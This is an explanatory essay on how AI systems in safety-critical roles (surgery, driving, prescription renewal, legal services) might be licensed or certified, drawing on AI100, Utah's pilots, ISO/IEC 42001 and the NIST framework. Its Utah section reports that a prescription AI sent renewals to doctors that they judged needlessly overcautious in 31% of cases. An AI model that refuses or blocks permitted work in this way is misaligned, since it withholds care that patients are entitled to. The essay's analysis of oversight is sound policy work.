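# Certifying AI systems for safety-critical roles: the question AI100 raised in 2016

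## What the 2016 report asked, and what a certificate can attest

In most countries a person needs a licence, or legal permission, to drive a car on a public road, operate on a patient or represent a client in court. The state, or a professional body acting for it, usually grants the licence to a named person or firm, and anyone who does the work without one breaks the law. A certificate, which is weaker than a licence, is an independent body's written statement that a person, product or organisation meets certain requirements. Licensing authorities often ask for certificates before they grant a licence, which is one reason people use the two words interchangeably in everyday speech.

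Both arrangements developed around human workers and the tools they use. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates them when a machine takes over work that the law reserves for licensed people. A panel of 17 researchers described this difficulty in September 2016, in the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The study began in 2014 (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*) and is based at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Every five years a new panel assesses the state of AI and its effects on society. *AI100* (Stanford HAI, 2026) stresses that the panels return to the same standing questions each time.

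The 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, focused on a typical North American city. Its third section covered public policy. In *Prospects and Recommendations for Public Policy (Annotated)*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) asked for policies that encourage helpful innovation and spread expertise, rather than "more" or "stricter" regulation.

### The certification paragraph

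AI100's *Policy and Legal Considerations (Annotated)* discusses licences in six sentences, as one of nine entries in a list of legal issues that also covers privacy, liability and taxation. The panel noted that AI substitutes for human skill, and that people often need "some certification or license" before they may drive, perform surgery or practise law. It concluded that lawmakers would have to work out "how to determine competency in an AI system", and thought they had already begun.

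The 2016 report describes a hypothetical robotics company that builds a surgical platform able to remove an appendix autonomously, and a hypothetical law firm that writes an application that gives legal advice. The panel found it legally unclear who in each case would have to pass the medical boards or the bar (the American examinations for doctors and lawyers), and where.

Whether a surgical robot is competent and who should be licensed for its work are separate questions. Answering the first takes a test that would show whether the robot can remove an appendix safely enough. Even if a hospital had flawless statistics proving that the robot did better than its surgeons, the law still wouldn't specify whether the robotics company, the engineers who wrote the control software, the hospital or the robot itself should take the board exams. A legislature could also name the company as licence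 holder without having an exam to give it.

The "where" raises a separate difficulty. American states license doctors and lawyers separately, so a lawyer admitted in Ohio cannot simply open a practice in Texas, but a client in either state can use the law firm's application immediately.

The panel did not propose a scheme or name a test, an examining body or a licence holder. Its only reference for the passage is a text that panel member Ryan Calo, a law professor, contributed to a German parliamentary committee that June. The panel did know that one regulator, the US road-safety agency, had made a start by determining that a self-driving system, rather than the people in the car, could count as the "driver".

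Other entries in the list suggest that permission in advance might matter more for AI than for earlier machines, because compensation after an injury may be less certain. Tort law, which compensates people for injuries, generally covers only harm that someone could have foreseen. AI100 warned that AI may behave in ways its designers do not expect, in which case a court might find nobody liable and leave a blameless victim uncompensated.

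The examples also widen the subject beyond physical safety. Removing an appendix is safety-critical in the ordinary sense because a mistake can kill. A client who gets bad legal advice may lose a house, a claim or the right to stay in the country without being physically harmed. The panel was asking about restricted work in general, so a test of physical safety, however good, would cover only part of the question.

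### Separate rules for separate industries

The panel agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, because AI is not one thing with a clear definition and its risks differ greatly between domains. It said various industries would instead need, to varying degrees and over time, their own rules for software that contains AI.

AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future* describes this as already the American practice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI in medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration oversees drones in regulated airspace, and two other agencies oversee consumer products and financial markets. The FDA's work is especially relevant to certification because the agency examines both the product and how the maker produces it, including software engineering standards.

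There is a strong case for certifying AI industry by industry, because a requirement has to be specific before anyone can test against it. "Safe AI" is not specific, but "removes an inflamed appendix with no more than this rate of complications" might be. The approach works less well where an industry's rules concern only humans, as the panel's own examples show. American medicine had the FDA to examine devices as well as boards to examine doctors, so there was at least an agency that could examine a surgical robot. The legal profession had authorities that admitted and disciplined people, but no counterpart of the FDA to examine a legal product before its release. The panel partly acknowledged this problem when it noted a "growing disconnect" between governing AI context by context and thinking about the themes that industries share. The European Union later adopted a single AI Act that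 applies across industries, though it still sorts systems largely by use.

The panel raised two practical obstacles that apply to any certification scheme, general or not. The first is deciding what to examine. Developers build modern software from library components, which may come from several vendors and serve many different applications. AI100 thought it neither feasible nor desirable to hold every developer to the standards of the rarest and most critical uses, but equally unwise to let unregulated components into safety-critical systems. Whoever certifies the surgical robot therefore has to decide how far down into its components the certificate extends.

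The other obstacle is that officials may lack the expertise to judge a system's safety. They may then refuse a promising application, or take the industry's word and approve one that nobody has properly vetted. The panel therefore recommended, first, building up technical knowledge at all levels of government. Its second recommendation was to remove barriers to outside research, because some readings of American computer-crime and copyright law left it uncertain whether independent researchers could legally reverse-engineer and evaluate proprietary AI systems.

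### Calo's questions about thresholds and tests

Calo (2017) took the subject further in the "Safety and Certification" section of *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, beginning with how safe a system must be and how anyone would know. Regulators of commercial aviation and food set specific safety standards and rules for how firms must meet them. No such requirements existed for many robots.

Members of Congress had suggested that the public should accept driverless cars once they drive more safely than people. Calo thought this threshold inadequate. It does not specify whether the cars must be safer than a person alone or than a person helped by the latest safety features, whether they must be safer overall or in all driving conditions, or by how much. A car that crashes half as often as a human on dry motorways but twice as often in snow could pass an overall test and fail one that covers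 all conditions. Engineers can measure both crash rates, but they have no special authority to decide which should count, so Calo treats the threshold as a question of policy, not technology.

Calo then turns to verification, covering who should test a system and how. The tester could be the government, an independent third party or the industry. The methods include unit testing (checking each piece of software alone), fault injection (causing failures on purpose to see how the system copes), virtualization (running it in a simulated setting) and supervision. None of this work carries over easily from one use to another. Regulators who had set the thresholds for delivery drones or warehouse robots might have to start again for machines that deliver along pavements or prepare fast food.

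Calo then turns to tasks that require proof of skill when a human performs them. Society has sometimes dispensed with that proof once a technology had proved capable under supervision. An aeroplane's autopilot, for example, does not have to go through flight school or pass a pilot's examination. But aviation authorities do approve autopilots as equipment, and society could waive the examination because a licensed pilot stays in the cockpit.

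Supervised use is a much poorer guide in the other cases Calo raises. An autonomous surgical robot is valuable because it brings skills to places where nobody has them, so nobody there is qualified to supervise it. A developer could first gather evidence in a well-staffed hospital, but would then have to show that the results hold in a remote clinic with no surgeon to step in.

Systems that give legal, health or financial advice raise a different problem. Human advisers owe their clients fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act loyally and in the client's interest, and the law has tied those duties to human judgement. An application might consistently give correct answers without anyone being able to say that it is loyal. Surgeons and lawyers attend professional school and then take an examination. Calo doubted whether that model would suit a world full of AI, but offered no replacement.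 The article is explicitly a list of questions, but it improves on the 2016 paragraph by dividing "determine competency" into separate decisions about the threshold, the tester, the method and the duties that go with the work.

AI100 has hardly returned to the subject. The 2016 chapter was annotated in 2021, but that edition keeps the paragraph's original wording. The governance chapter of the 2021 report, *How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?*, has a sentence on the emergence of third-party certification and testing efforts, and mentions in passing the question of whether AI should count as a device, an aid or a replacement for workers. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists all twelve takeaways from the November 2026 report, and none concerns certification or licensing.

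### People, products and organisations

Existing certificates concern people, products or organisations, and a separate international standard covers the certifiers of each. ISO/IEC 17024 sets rules for bodies that certify people, ISO/IEC 17065 for those that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for those that certify management systems, meaning the way an organisation runs its processes.

For a product such as a bicycle helmet, certification starts with a requirement. A published standard limits how much shock may reach a dummy head when a tester drops the helmet onto an anvil. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that something meets set requirements, and either the maker or an outside body may carry it out. Calo's "self-certification by industry" is conformity assessment by the maker. It is not certification in the strict sense, because no independent body states that the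 product meets the requirements. When an outside laboratory tests the helmet, buyers have to trust the laboratory, and accreditation supports that trust. Accreditation is official recognition, usually from a national accreditation body, that a certifier or laboratory is competent.

Each link depends on the one before it. An accredited laboratory cannot certify anything without a standard to test against, and a good standard is of little use if no assessor understands the technology. The panel's worry about officials without technical knowledge concerned the assessor, while Calo's questions about "safer than humans" concern the requirement.

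Certifying people looks similar but rests on a different kind of inference. A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour, on a few roads, usually in daylight, yet the licence also covers night, ice and cities the candidate has never seen. This is reasonable because the examiner already knows a great deal about people, including that someone who can park and yield at a junction can almost certainly tell a child from a plastic bag. A food-safety auditor, by contrast, reads a bakery's records, watches the cleaning and questions the staff, then certifies how the bakery works without vouching for any particular loaf.

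A good mark on the surgeon's exam would be weaker evidence of competence for a robot that removes appendixes than for a human, because the examiner cannot use knowledge of people to infer what the exam didn't test. The exam was also never meant to be sufficient on its own, since human candidates take it after years of medical school and supervised practice. A disciplinary board would have little hold over software, which has no career to lose and may be running in a hundred hospitals at once.

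Treating the robot as a product, like the helmet, is more promising. Testers can measure its cutting, its suturing and its response to a power failure. But a surgeon also decides whether to operate, notices when the appendix is healthy and the problem lies elsewhere, and knows when to stop and call for help. A product test covers only situations that somebody specified in advance, and much of a professional's value comes from handling situations that nobody specified. A software update may also change the robot after the laboratory has tested it. Product testing suits the legal application even less well, because there is no laboratory test for fiduciary duty.

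The remaining candidate is the company. Unlike the robot, it can hold a licence, pay damages and lose its right to trade, so it is a natural choice to bear the duties. But a certificate for its processes, the kind offered under the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, is like the bakery's certificate. It gives some reason to expect good work but does not establish that this version of this robot can remove an appendix.

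The aside in the 2021 report helps show where the difficulty begins. If the robot is a device, the rules for products cover it. If it is an aid, those rules still apply, and the surgeon who uses it remains licensed and answerable for the operation. Hospitals have long relied on this combination of a registered institution, approved equipment and a licensed person who supplies the judgement. If the robot replaces the surgeon, the hospital's registration and the equipment's approval can stay unchanged, but the surgeon's licence no longer covers anyone in the room, and someone has to decide who or what takes its place.

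## Deciding who holds the licence and how competence is shown

By late 2026, software was driving paying passengers, renewing prescriptions and preparing small debt claims, so several authorities had already had to decide who or what would take the place of the licensed human. Road authorities gave permission to companies. Medical and legal regulators kept a licensed person on the paperwork, even where that person might have little involvement in individual decisions.

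### Driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, acted first, telling Google in a February 2016 letter that if nobody in a car can drive it, the "driver" is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". The letter concerned federal equipment standards, many of which mention a driver when they specify where a control or mirror must go. The letter did not permit the software to drive on any road, and Google did not have to show NHTSA how well the software drove. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against those standards, and the agency intervenes afterwards if it finds a defect.

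States decide who may use the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to companies, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and then for public use. An applicant describes the conditions its system can handle, submits its testing record and shows that it can pay $5 million in damages. The department can also suspend permits. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Smaller offences took longer to address because traffic tickets are issued to drivers. California police have been able to issue the manufacturer with a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule only since July 2026.

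Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company called the authorised self-driving entity vouches for the car and answers to the regulator for how it drives. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is in control. If there is no such person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Anyone hurt in a crash can claim from the car's insurer, which can then claim against the company.

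Under the act, ministers must also set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is one answer to Calo's question about which humans the machine must beat. Average crash figures include drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, so a system could beat the average and still fail the British test. But no one publishes a crash rate for careful and competent drivers alone, so an assessor would have to estimate one. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with detailed rules on evidence to come first.

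Unlike the United States, countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations require an authority to approve a vehicle before it is sold. The first binding UN rule on automated driving dates from 2020 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The authority examines the maker's safety processes as well as the car's behaviour in tests. Drafts of a broader UN regulation kept both checks and added monitoring after sale.

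The strongest evidence on robotaxis comes from their use. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared the crash rate of Waymo, Google's sister company, over 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers in the same cities. They found that Waymo had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury. Waymo's own researchers led the study, and they used ordinary traffic, which includes drunk drivers, as the benchmark.

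### Medicine: prescription renewals in Utah

Medicine offers the fullest record because Utah published much of the paperwork. In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). The chatbot belongs to Doctronic, a New York start-up, and operates in a regulatory sandbox, where officials suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time.

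A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. The system checks a pharmacy database, then either approves another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The approved list still had about 190 drugs, including blood thinners, antidepressants and contraceptives.

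The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) commits the state's licensing division not to take action against Doctronic for what would otherwise be unlicensed practice, as long as the company keeps to the terms. The agreement also relaxes some telehealth rules, including a duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

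According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agreements do not license AI companies to practise, and every prescription goes out under a human physician's name and existing licence. In the original agreement, the division promised not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handled, provided the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. The prescription therefore keeps its usual legal form, but the physician takes on less professional risk than a prescriber normally would.

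Injured patients can still sue, and the company must either insure itself or hold malpractice cover that includes AI-related risks. But Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, Utah state officials listed clearer liability terms among the pilot's improvements.

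The agreement reduces human review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision after it is made. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first stage by requiring 250 renewals within each group of drugs before that group can advance. It also dropped flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a barbiturate, from the list.

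Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. After a second doctor reviewed those cases, at least one doctor had judged 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. Doctors agreed with 69% of the referrals and thought the other 31% overcautious. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. The state has started an independent review.

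The 97% is also generous because only disputed renewals were reconsidered, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have disagreed when it failed to ask about a symptom. Doctronic's agreement lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. For a similar pilot by Legion Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy required more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Neither of Doctronic's figures would have met those requirements if measured in the same way.

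About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents, though outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage and a doctor was still approving every renewal, despite headlines about an AI that renews prescriptions without a doctor.

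### The medical board's objection and the federal gap

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had gone live, and on 20 April 2026 it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to check the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that check may stay on outdated treatment for years.

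The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and they reminded the board that its role was advisory. This was a fair answer about the first stage, but the later stages are meant to let patients get the drug without a doctor checking first. The American College of Physicians objected to that step in June, arguing that doctors sometimes discover that a patient is getting worse when they handle a refill request. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

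Utah can suspend only its own rules. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but it has not approved the pilot, and a later administration could take a different view. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asked whether a newer Utah system is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before launch, and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all.

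The system she was discussing, from Nolla Health, issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. It chooses among preapproved treatments using facial images and structured clinical data. Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients and check those for the next 500 after they are issued. Such pilots can advance only with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that require the system to block the request or hand it over.

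The programme was growing quickly by then. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state was also bringing in outside evaluators, which partly answers the complaint that companies grade their own systems.

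### Proposals to license AI clinicians

A Utah pilot can last 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions, so a state that likes the results eventually needs a permanent arrangement. One option is to license the AI. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) starts from the limits of device regulation. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks such as reading one kind of scan. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued that a general model that interprets laboratory results, sets doses and counsels patients is more like a human practitioner.

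Under the proposal, a developer would obtain a licence for its base model, and the licensing authority would define the model's scope of practice. According to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, the model would have to reach minimum scores in each permitted area, then work under supervision in an accredited clinic, and might face regular retesting afterwards. According to Penn LDI, the authority could order fixes, suspend or revoke the licence, and publish a database of disciplined models. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for higher-risk work or work under a restricted licence, and developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy in lower-risk work.

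This scheme is one of the few that specify both who holds the licence and how competence is tested, the two parts of the 2016 question. Penn LDI reported that three health-policy researchers, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter, have endorsed it for systems that plan and act without supervision. Utah officials have presented a version to their medical board as one of several long-term models, in which FDA-evaluated training would be followed by a "digital residency" monitored by the state.

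Lobbying groups have drafted more permissive state bills. The *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, would create a separate board for autonomous medicine and require a two-thirds vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. The board could therefore expand an AI's permitted work more easily than restrict it, which is a poor design if evidence of harm arrives after approval. The institute's later *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) treats AI as a "provider" with a state licence, and requires malpractice cover and the patient's informed consent. The *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, a conservative group that drafts model state laws, covers any system that performs patient-specific clinical work, whatever its autonomy. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI systems prescribe.

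*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the Bressman proposal in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, identifies two difficulties: defining the responsible party and finding regulators with enough expertise. The responsible party is hard to define because one company may train the base model, another may adapt it for prescribing, and a hospital may then connect it to its own records. If the system misses a drug interaction because the records arrived incomplete, a licence held by the first company does little to settle who was at fault. Suspending a widely used model could also interrupt care in every clinic that relies on it, whereas colleagues can take over a suspended doctor's patients.

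### Law

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law in 2025 as its first AI-based firm. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The firm holds the authorisation, and named solicitors are responsible for whatever the system produces. The SRA asked how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and manage the risk of invented content, but it did not set the software an examination. The system is not allowed to propose case law, because language models sometimes make up precedents, and it needs the client's approval before each step.

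This works partly because the job is narrow. A small debt claim follows a set procedure, and a solicitor can check the output against an invoice and a contract. The arrangement would be harder to defend for a system that advised on divorce, where much depends on facts the client has not thought to mention.

American states generally forbid anyone but a lawyer to give legal advice on a person's particular situation, and most also bar non-lawyers from owning law firms. English law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for drafting wills and contracts, amounted to unauthorised practice of law. The Texas legislature responded by exempting such software if it carried a clear notice that it was not a substitute for a lawyer. Users of the exempted software had nobody who owed them a lawyer's duties.

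In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Because the case was about misleading advertising, it required evidence for the company's claim but did not create a competence standard that a legal AI could meet.

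### Examinations and simulated cases

Medicine has gone furthest in testing AI on the kind of problems its practitioners face. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. It was also more cost-effective than the physicians.

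The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether a system so good at rare diseases would also recognise common ones. Most of the patients a licensed doctor sees have ordinary illnesses, so a pass mark based only on the journal's cases would leave most of a doctor's work untested.

The score is still strong evidence of skill with difficult diagnoses, and few human candidates could match it, but it leaves much of a doctor's work untested. Someone has already selected the information in a simulated case, whereas a real patient may forget to mention a medicine, hide how much they drink or describe the wrong pain. The system also did not have to treat anyone, notice that a treatment was failing or persuade a frightened patient to go to hospital. An average score does not distinguish harmless errors from fatal ones. An examiner could reasonably accept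 a system that is wrong 20% of the time if it identifies uncertain cases and calls for help, and reject one that is wrong 5% of the time with complete confidence.

The number of cases in a test also limits what it can show. Microsoft's 2025 test used 304 cases. Even a perfect score would show only that the error rate on similar cases was probably below about 1%, and 1% is far too high a rate for fatal errors.

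### Records of use

That 1% comes from a simple rule. If a surgical robot fails in a fraction *p* of its operations, and each operation is independent, the chance of *n* operations in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a robot failing at rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of completing it. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 operations without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs roughly 4,700 operations.

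Utah's stages look small by this measure. If Doctronic's first 250 patients all came through without a serious error, the state could conclude only that the serious error rate was below about 1.2%. If all 1,250 patients in the first two stages did, the limit would fall to 0.24%, or 1 in 417. Trials of this size can reveal a bad system, but they cannot rule out a drug interaction that the system misses once in 2,000 renewals. Legion's pass mark has a similar weakness. A system could reach it with four disagreements in 250 requests, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate above 3%.

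The RAND study *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Even this would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

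Injuries are much more common than deaths, so their rate can be estimated from fewer miles. This is why Waymo's 56.7 million miles could support a finding about serious injuries but were too few to establish the death rate. A regulator can use less severe crashes as a guide to fatal ones, but has to assume that the two rates rise and fall together. That assumption could be wrong, because a system might avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still have one rare fault that kills people.

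The rule also assumes that the trials resemble future use and that the system stays the same. A software update breaks the second assumption. Even if the surgical robot has completed 3,000 operations without a failure, a new version of it has, strictly speaking, no record. Most of the old evidence may still apply if engineers changed only the colour of a warning light. But retraining a neural network can alter the numerical settings that produce all of its behaviour, and improving its performance in one kind of case can worsen it in another. Rerunning the old tests on the new version would catch only some of these changes.

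The problem arose soon after Doctronic's first results, when its co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the renewals it had been too cautious about. That would probably help patients, but it would also make the system more likely to approve renewals it shouldn't, which is the more dangerous mistake. The 91% agreement rate was measured before any such change. Mello has warned of vendors winning acceptance for one product and then altering it under lighter scrutiny. In the pilots that start new treatments, Utah already returns a system to full physician review after a severe adverse event. Doing so after every substantial update would give each version its own track record, but it would take up some of the doctors' time that the pilots are meant to save.

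## What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework can vouch for

If software changes every few weeks, its record is always partly out of date. The company that makes the changes is more stable, and an auditor can find out who approves a new version, which tests it must pass and what happens when a hospital reports a problem. Companies can obtain a certificate on that basis under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers much of the same ground but doesn't lead to a certificate.

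### The clauses and the list of controls

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Like other management system standards, it covers a company's processes, not the performance of its products. It is meant for organisations of any size that provide or use AI (ISO/IEC, 2023).

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. A company that makes surgical robots, for example, must first describe its business, the people its robots affect, and the part of the company that the management system covers. Its top managers must then adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The planning clause requires the company to assess its AI risks, plan how to treat them, and separately assess the effects on individuals and society. The remaining clauses require it to provide competent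 staff, keep documents, carry out its plans, check the results through monitoring and internal audits, and correct what went wrong. Standards for quality and information security use the same clause numbers, so a company that already follows one can extend its existing system.

Annex A adds a list of controls, which are measures for changing a risk, such as a procedure for recording where training data came from. Mohandas counts 38 controls under nine objectives and notes that a company need not adopt them all. The company must write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and explains why it included or excluded each one. A hospital that only buys AI might leave out controls on development. The robot's maker could hardly leave those out, and might need to add controls of its own.

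The contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) lists safety and robustness under Annex C. That annex is non-binding guidance that gives examples of objectives a company might choose. The standard requires the maker to set objectives and pursue them, but it doesn't specify a maximum complication rate for an appendectomy.

### Auditing the maker of a surgical robot

An audit begins with the scope. The maker might seek a certificate for its whole business or only for the division that builds the robot. A buyer who doesn't read the scope could easily think the certificate covers more than it does. Amazon Web Services' first certificate, in November 2024, covered four AI services out of the hundreds of services the company sells.

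Auditors then read the policy, the risk assessments and the statement of applicability to see whether the company is ready. On site, they compare the documents with what people do. They might pick one software release, ask for its test results, find out who approved it and trace how the company handled later complaints. They check only a sample of releases.

If the auditors find an unmet requirement, called a nonconformity, the company has to correct it. A serious one holds up the certificate until the auditors have verified the correction, while a minor one needs an acceptable plan for correcting it. Someone outside the audit team makes the final decision on certification. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. The certifier can suspend or withdraw it before it expires.

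A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the certifiers. ISO (2025) justifies it on the grounds that auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles AI risks and data quality. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) bars a certifier from advising a client on AI management or risk management, and from doing the client's internal audits under another name. The audit team must understand the client's technical area, which for the robot might be computer vision in healthcare, although no single auditor has to know everything. Certifiers calculate audit time from the number of people who work on the AI, then adjust for other factors.

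These rules partly answer the AI100 panel's worry about assessors who don't understand the technology, but the auditors apply their expertise to the company's management. The same draft requires a certifier to have liability cover, through insurance or another mechanism. According to a note, this cover is intended only for damage from failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 and "is not product liability."

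Suppose the maker's test plan calls for 300 supervised operations without a fatal error, and the robot completes them. The auditors can confirm that the company set this target in advance, recorded the results and had managers review them before release. The company may deserve a certificate for this. Yet a robot that makes a fatal error in one operation in 200 has about a 22% chance of completing 300 operations without one. The certificate would be equally valid whether the true rate was one in 200 or one in 20,000. An auditor might well doubt that 300 operations are enough, but the standard sets no minimum that the company must meet.

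Speeki, a compliance company, warns clients that certification does not mean anyone has approved or validated each AI system. The maker would still need a medical-device regulator to approve the robot. But the company's management certificate can form part of a wider scheme for certifying products. The published ISO/IEC (2025) text allows a product certifier to reuse that certificate and avoid repeating checks.

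### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, released in January 2023 at Congress's direction, divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers the whole organisation and includes deciding who has the authority to stop a release. The other three apply to a particular system. To "map" the surgical robot's risks, its maker would describe the patients, the operation and the setting, including whether a surgeon is nearby. It would then "measure" those risks with tests and "manage" them by, for example, restricting the robot to hospitals with a surgeon on call.

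NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- validity and reliability, meaning that it does its intended job consistently
- safety for people, property and the environment
- security against attack, and resilience when something unexpected happens
- accountability and transparency, so that people can find out how developers built it and who answers for it
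- explainability and interpretability, so that users can understand how it reached an output and what the output means
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including control of harmful bias

NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and warns that these characteristics can conflict. For instance, a more accurate model may be harder to interpret.

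The definitions are useful because they show what a testable requirement would need to contain. Following an ISO/IEC document, NIST defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". An examiner could apply this to the robot once someone had specified the time interval, the conditions and what counts as a failure. NIST leaves those choices, and the pass marks, to human judgement. But it insists that developers report accuracy together with realistic test sets that represent the expected use, which would rule out relying on rare textbook cases.

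NIST's framework is voluntary, as its *AI Risk Management Framework* page states, and a company that follows it receives no certificate. Other authorities can still give it legal weight. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially follows NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. That profile, published in July 2024, applies the general framework to generative AI.

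Since then NIST has been quicker to start new projects than to revise its guidance. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) still listed this task in March, and the agency's website describes the revision as unfinished. Removing those references need not alter the guidance on reliability or safety. The effect on the fairness guidance is harder to predict, and it could matter clinically if the robot made more mistakes with some groups of patients than with others.

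The addition most relevant to safety-critical work is a planned profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed that the profile should help operators turn their needs into requirements for suppliers. These include predictable behaviour, explainable decisions, fail-safe operation and the ability to lose some functions without failing completely. One example is a plant-monitoring system that watches for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified it. Such requirements are much closer to being testable than "trustworthy" is. At the end of September, however, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) page, which the agency keeps updating, still listed the profile as a concept note.

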